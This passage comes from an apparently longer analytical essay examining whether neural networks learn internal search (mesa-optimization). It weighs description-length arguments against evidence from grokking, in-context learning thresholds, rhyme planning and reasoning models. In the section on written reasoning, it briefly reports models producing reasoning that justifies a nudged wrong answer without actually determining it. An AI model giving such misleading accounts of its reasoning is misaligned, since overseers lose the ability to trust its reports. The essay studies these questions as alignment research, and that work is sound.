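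This resembles MDL, which also favours a rule over a table only when there are enough examples. But weight decay penalizes large weights, not long descriptions. Small weights happen to favour the compact rule on modular addition, but the exact solution for counting letters needs a large weight, so the same kind of penalty works against it. Grokking is good evidence that training can replace a memorized table with a general rule, but it does not show that this happens because the rule is shorter.

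### How much the solutions vary

If low path dependence holds anywhere, it should hold for modular addition, and the evidence there mostly supports it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, which generates images, also groks the task when the numbers are pictures, and that it too uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles. So a very different kind of network learns a similar method.

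The details of the learned circuit vary more. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that training settings could change the circuit a network learned, and that simple networks without attention used many more frequencies than one-layer transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network with favorable starting values come to dominate during training. Random starting values may therefore determine which frequencies a network uses without determining whether it uses rotations.

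A network's architecture can also change the path of training. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the architecture to leave less freedom for memorizing, with the aim of skipping the long memorization phase. A defender who attributes a missing algorithm to the path could test that claim with a similar experiment, by making the algorithm easier to reach and checking whether the network learns it.

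### Grokking in a large language model

Small networks can grok because they see the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas large language models see most of their training text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters, at ten points during its training. They counted a text as memorized once the model's error on it was low and stayed near its final value.

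The model memorized different groups of texts at different times, and its scores on related benchmark questions began to improve steadily only later, so there was no single moment of grokking. The delay was longer for texts memorized later, and mathematics and coding questions needed many more memorized texts than common-sense questions did.

OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer sends its input to a few of many small subnetworks. Li and colleagues compared the routes that different texts took through these experts and found that the routes became more alike after the error on the texts had levelled off. The model was apparently still learning to use the same parts for several texts, the kind of saving that description-length pressure would favour.

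The comparison with modular addition is loose, however. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that reads each text about once can have a low error on a text it has not yet seen, so it need not have stored the texts counted as "memorized". They also grouped benchmark questions by when the model began answering them correctly, so each group's accuracy would jump at that time whatever the cause. The real evidence is the delay between the matching training texts and the jump, and measuring it depends on matching texts to questions by similarity of content. Even at face value, the result shows only that the model came to share parts late. It does not show that an exact algorithm or a search developed late.

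### A general ability that fades

More training can also move a network away from a general method. In-context learning is the ability to use examples in the prompt without changing the weights. If a prompt labels a strange symbol as "7" and then shows the symbol again, a network can copy the label from the prompt. If the symbol had the same label throughout training, the network can instead recall the label from its weights.

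Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where they could predict correctly either by learning in context or by relying on information stored in their weights. Across a range of model sizes and datasets, in-context learning appeared first and then often disappeared as the networks came to rely on their weights.

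In-context learning is presumably the shorter strategy when there are many labels, since the copying rule stays the same length while stored labels add up. Its disappearance is therefore some evidence against a strong preference for short descriptions. But the training error kept falling during the change, so the later strategy probably fitted the data better, and a better fit can outweigh even a substantial preference for brevity. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the rise and fall in a simplified model with a gate that selects between in-context and in-weight prediction, and identified properties of the data that lead to each. Fine-tuning a large language model on different sets of prompts produced similar behaviour.

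The path of training plays a larger part in a later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the model ends up with a hybrid strategy, which uses both the weights and the context and shares some circuits with in-context learning. In their set-up, in-context learning, the general strategy, could not emerge quickly by itself. It appeared only because the hybrid, which later replaced it, was slowly developing at the same time. They also found a set-up in which in-context learning lasts.

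These results make it a weak defence to say that search would appear with more training. With more training, models learn the general rule for modular addition but lose the general strategy in the in-context learning experiments. A defender therefore has to explain why search would appear late in training, as the general rule does, and why it would then persist.

### Learning programs piece by piece

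Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks suspect that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that fit data. On this view, training tends to find simple programs made of reusable parts. In one image classifier, for example, the detector for dog heads takes input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The classifier reuses its simpler detectors of edges and textures for many kinds of object.

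An exhaustive search through programs would take far too long, so the view needs an account of how gradient descent finds good ones. One conjecture is that programs with shared parts lie close together in the space of weights, and that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones. Training could then add one piece at a time, with each addition improving the network. The program matters here as well as the function it computes, because two networks can give the same answers on every input and still develop differently under further training if small changes to their weights have different effects.

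If the conjecture is right, networks would learn a compact method whose parts are useful separately, and miss one that works only when complete. This would explain why training misses the short program of a pseudorandom number generator, because a partly correct generator predicts nothing and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The conjecture still lacks a precise definition of what a program inside a network is, or of when two such programs are close. It also gives no general reason to expect search, since a large collection of heuristics is a program made of parts too.

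### Leaving an exact solution

The difficulty of reaching an exact algorithm through training cannot explain every case where a network lacks one. In the formal-language experiments, gradient descent drifted away from exact weights even when networks started with them, so the cause in those cases must be what training rewards. The drift was sometimes small, and the two explanations can both be true, since some algorithms may be hard to reach while the usual objectives fail to preserve others.

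In ungrokking, a network also moves away from a general solution it has already reached. This is weaker evidence against the compression argument, because with few enough training examples, a table of the answers may be shorter than the rule.

### The reachability of search

If the path of training matters, defenders cannot infer that a network learns search just because search is short to describe. They also have to show that training can build a search procedure through steps that each improve performance. Some kinds of search look like they could be built this way. In chess, looking one move ahead already helps, and a network can extend that ability to three moves. In Sokoban, a rule that extends a path by one square is useful before the network can plan a whole route. The networks described earlier learned such abilities, so training can produce at least limited look-ahead.

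Heuristics are even easier for training to reach, because each one helps by itself. They also leave less for search to improve. If heuristics already handle 95% of situations correctly, a search procedure can improve only the other 5%, and a partly formed one may improve none of them.

Wentworth's general-purpose routine faces a harder version of this problem than chess look-ahead does. Its main advantage is that it can serve many goals, but a network that already has a specialised routine for each goal gains no accuracy by merging them. Any benefit from merging would have to come from smaller weights. In modular addition, a general circuit did grow while memorized answers already fit the training data, but that happened because weight decay favoured the circuit and training was very long. Nobody has shown that a general search procedure needs smaller weights than the heuristics it would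 replace. Researchers could test this by training a network until heuristics solve its task, continuing with weight decay for many more passes over the data, and checking whether a search procedure takes over.

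## The reply that search appears above a threshold of capability

A defender of the compression argument could dismiss a negative result from that experiment by arguing that search is worthwhile only when tasks are too varied and difficult for any reasonably sized set of heuristics. Small or narrow networks would then be the wrong place to look for it. Hubinger and colleagues held a version of this view in 2019, before most of the evidence about learned search existed. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and noted that a few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe.

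### Where a threshold could come from

Their toy model shows how variety could produce a threshold. With a budget of P bits, N kinds of situation and a cost of f(x) for x bits of search at run time, training chooses the x that maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Without search, each kind of situation gets P/N bits. Search adds x bits in every situation and takes away f(x)/N, so it is worth having if some affordable x satisfies

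N > f(x)/x.

The threshold is therefore the lowest price per bit at which training can buy search.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. As an illustration that is not in their paper, let f(x) = F + x² for any x above zero, where F is a fixed cost of building a working search procedure at all, and let f(0) = 0. The price per bit is then F/x + x, which is lowest when x is the square root of F. Search is worth having only if N exceeds twice that square root. If F is 2,500, the threshold is 100 kinds of situation. With a budget of 20,000 bits, each situation gets:

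| Kinds of situation | Bits without search | Bits with the best amount of search |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 362.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 137.5 |

As N passes 100, the best amount of search jumps from zero to 50 bits. A network just below the threshold would do no search, and defenders need this to discount the networks examined so far. But the jump comes entirely from the fixed term F. If F were zero, the best amount of search would be N/2 bits at every level of variety, and even narrow networks should search a little.

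The budget P matters only because it has to be large enough for training to produce search. With a budget below 2,500 bits, search does not appear however varied the tasks are. From 5,000 bits up, increasing the budget does not change how much variety is needed. The model therefore supports a threshold of task variety, but gives no reason to think that more training on the same range of tasks will eventually produce search.

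It also assumes that every kind of situation needs a completely different policy. If each heuristic worked in ten kinds of situation, the threshold in the example would rise from 100 to 1,000. The assumption again amounts to comparing search with a lookup table. Hubinger and colleagues further assume that the effort needed to build a search procedure hardly depends on N, since search looks much the same in any environment. They admit that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into kinds at several levels. For the Sokoban planner, for instance, N is 1 if one counts games and 900,000 if one counts training levels.

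Description length gives a different threshold, such as the 143 mazes at which a general solver became the shortest description in the earlier calculation. But passing such a threshold isn't enough for training to find the shortest description. With a few hundred training strings, the exact letter-counter is already shorter overall than its rivals, yet ordinary training still doesn't find it.

### Thresholds that researchers have measured

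Variety in the training tasks produces a fairly sharp change in one well-studied case. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), a transformer was given examples generated by an unknown linear rule and had to predict further outputs. The rules used in training came from a fixed pool. When the pool held up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved much like a predictor limited to those rules and could not handle new ones. Above roughly 2,900 rules, it learned much as it would have from an unlimited supply and could handle new rules. Training for four times as long made little difference to these results.

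Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade between error and length. They compare a memorizing predictor, which stores the D rules or tasks in the pool, with a generalizing predictor, which knows only how such tasks arise. After T training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γ · T^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

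Here ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the training error, and ΔK is the extra length of the memorizing predictor, rescaled by a power that the researchers fit to the data. They also fit the constants α and γ. They estimate the lengths by running each predictor's code and data through ordinary compression programs. A larger pool makes the memorizing predictor longer and leaves the generalizing one unchanged, so it favours the generalizing predictor.

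With only three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted how transformers behaved in regression, classification and guessing the contents of urns. Across the three tasks, its predicted preference for one predictor over the other had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the networks' preference. This is good evidence that something like description-length pressure can create a threshold. However, the general rule in these experiments is a statistical estimate and the alternative is a list of memorized tasks, so the results do not establish a threshold at which search is favoured over heuristics.

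Two of their other results are problems for defenders. First, at moderate levels of variety, the general strategy appears early and then gives way to memorizing as training continues, because memorizing has an advantage in error that grows with T, while the difference in length stays fixed. The time this takes rises faster than the number of tasks. If α were one half, doubling ΔK alone would quadruple it. Second, transformers with wider layers memorized more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially with width. A larger network therefore needed more varied tasks before it used the general rule, whereas Wentworth's appeal to spare parameters suggests that it should need no more.

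Length may not be the cause of the threshold. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) study a small transformer and attribute the same change to the relative speeds at which its memorizing and generalizing parts learn. They also explain the later loss of the general strategy without appealing to limited capacity. The explanations from length and learning speed may overlap, since a shorter mechanism could also be quicker to learn, but on Nguyen and Reddy's account a threshold of variety is not evidence that training favors short descriptions.

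### Planning a rhyme

Language models are a fairer test of the reply than game-playing networks, because their training text covers a very wide range of tasks. Much of the evidence about whether they plan comes from rhyming verse. A model writes a line one word at a time. It could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a comparison to a starving rabbit. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the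 line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed its plans. Two candidate words were active at once, but the researchers did not show that the model works out a line for each and compares the results, so this is planning ahead but hardly search in the narrow sense.

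How large a model has to be before it plans depends on the test. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with between one billion and 32 billion parameters. When they altered the activations at the end of a line to resemble those for a different rhyme, the models tended to end the next line with the new rhyme and chose different words on the way to it. In a second task, the researchers steered models from the answer "eye" towards "heart", and the article shifted from "an" to "a" before the noun appeared. Every model showed some planning, but small models showed less, and models that had also been trained to follow instructions showed more.

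Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, come closer to finding a threshold. They asked Qwen-3 models to continue prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an". The 14-billion-parameter model did so in over 80% of the cases that called for "an", while the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Small models also sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog" even though they had worked out that one dog was left.

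But the models with four and eight billion parameters already had features for the planned word. Multiplying the strength of these features by five made the models much more likely to choose "an". The output changes only when these features are strong enough to outweigh the models' bias toward the more common word "a", so an ability that grows gradually can seem to appear at a threshold when researchers measure only the output.

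Size is not the only influence. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that information about the coming rhyme becomes easier to read from the activations at the line break as models grow, in all three families they studied. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which take the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast is large, and Llama-3.1-70B makes almost no use of the information at the line break despite being the largest of the three models.

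These abilities also look separate. Maar and colleagues report that in Gemma2 9B, the parts that carry a planned rhyme contribute little when the model plans an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning in their models as piecemeal. They suggest that a model learns to plan first on tasks that are common or important for reducing its error, and only after it has exhausted simpler ways to reduce that error. Wentworth expected a single goal-independent routine, or at most a few. So far, larger models seem to have acquired more planning abilities without merging them, though even larger models might still merge them.

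### Longer plans within one pass

A rhyme requires only one decision in advance. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested longer chains. The model sees a graph in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point, and it has to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target, without writing out any steps. Each model was trained on branches of one length, and the training rewarded only the right answer.

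A transformer with 1.6 million parameters could learn to beat chance with up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off, reached seven. Qwen3-32B is 20,000 times the size of the small transformer but reached only two more steps. Larger models handled many branches much better than long ones.

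The models could carry out longer computations than they could discover. Training directly on six, seven or eight steps never raised their performance above chance, but some models that first learned on shorter branches could then handle up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the final answer gives too weak a signal for finding the whole method. This is the same difficulty of reachability. They also note that small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems can manage at least 15 steps.

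However, the task may not require search. In the small transformer, attention followed the correct path from the target back to the centre. In that direction, each point has only one predecessor, so the network never has to choose. The experiment mainly measures how many dependent steps a model can fit into one pass. A search that needs many such steps would face the same limit, and more capable models have raised that limit only slightly.

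### Search in written reasoning

A model that writes out its working can escape this limit, because each word it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. The model can then apply the same weights repeatedly and keep intermediate results in the text. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path from the target to the centre, the models solved graphs with twenty steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. Hubinger and colleagues had expected such memory to favour mesa-optimization, because it gives a network more time to finish a computation.

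Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often try an approach, check it, and start again if it fails. A model that proposes several solutions and keeps the one that passes its check is searching in the narrow sense, using its own trained weights. This is probably the best evidence for the reply, since weaker models did much less of it. But this search takes place in the written reasoning, so it isn't evidence that models also search within a single pass.

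A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote out reasoning that justified the answer but had not determined it. Xu and colleagues cite other work suggesting that written reasoning is more faithful when a model cannot do the task without it.

Compression might help explain why models search in text. A model that writes can reuse its weights for each repeated step, so search could have a much shorter description in such a model than in a network that must answer in a single pass.

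But reward for correct answers would explain the habit without any preference for brevity. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and can always recognise a correct solution. Ten independent attempts raise its success rate to

1 − 0.8^10,

or about 89%. Training that rewards correct answers would favour such a large gain even if the habit of retrying took many more bits to describe. Hanna and Ameisen add that ordinary training on text supplies the right next word after every wrong guess, so a model hardly suffers from planning badly. A model that learns by reward from its own output has to live with its mistakes.

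A model may also learn to search by imitating people, whose writing contains plenty of trial and error. Hubinger and colleagues made a related suggestion in 2019, that a system able to reason about people, who often optimize, might reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. To attribute search to compression, researchers would have to show that training picks search over longer heuristics that earn the same reward, and no one seems to have done so.

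In 2025 a dispute over puzzles raised doubts about whether written reasoning works at all on harder problems. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, river crossings and similar puzzles once these passed a certain size. Critics replied that some of the answers were too long for the permitted output (a tower of 15 disks takes 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, moves) and that some of the river crossings had no solution.

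The models in that dispute are now out of date, and current systems solve many tasks that people once cited as out of reach. But high or low scores reveal little about the mechanism. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, can be solved without search by moving the smallest disk in the same direction on every other turn and making the only other legal move in between. A model that succeeds may be following this rule, while one that fails may have learned the rule but made a mistake while applying it thousands of times.

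### Committing to a threshold

If defenders of this reply don't state the threshold, they can raise it whenever a network turns out to lack search, by saying that its tasks were too narrow or its training too short. Leela and the Sokoban planner each trained on a single game and learned to look ahead, so defenders who count them as evidence for learned search cannot dismiss other single-task networks merely because they are narrow.

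Even a measured boundary depends on a choice of measure. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the variety at which memorization turns into generalization, by finding where the test error is six times the training error. Another ratio would give another boundary. For search, defenders would first have to say what counts as search and how to count kinds of task. They could then commit themselves to predictions such as these:

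1. If researchers hold a network's size and training fixed and increase the variety of its tasks, search will appear near a level of variety named in advance. In the illustrative model above, making a search procedure four times as costly to build doubles that level.
2. Above the threshold, disabling the parts of a network that plan for one task will damage its planning for others. The results for rhyme and question answering in Gemma2 9B point the other way, so defenders would have to say how much more capable a model must be.
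3. The network will reach goals that never occurred in training almost as well as familiar ones, provided that they belong to the same environment.
4. At a given level of variety, a larger network will be at least as likely to search as a smaller one, as Wentworth's argument from volume implies.
5. Search will persist if training continues on the same tasks.
6. A penalty on description length will lower the threshold, and a penalty on running time will raise it, in line with what Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019.

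Only the experiment with penalties tests compression in particular. The 2019 model produces a threshold from variety alone, so search could appear exactly where defenders expect it even if a preference for short descriptions played no part in producing it.
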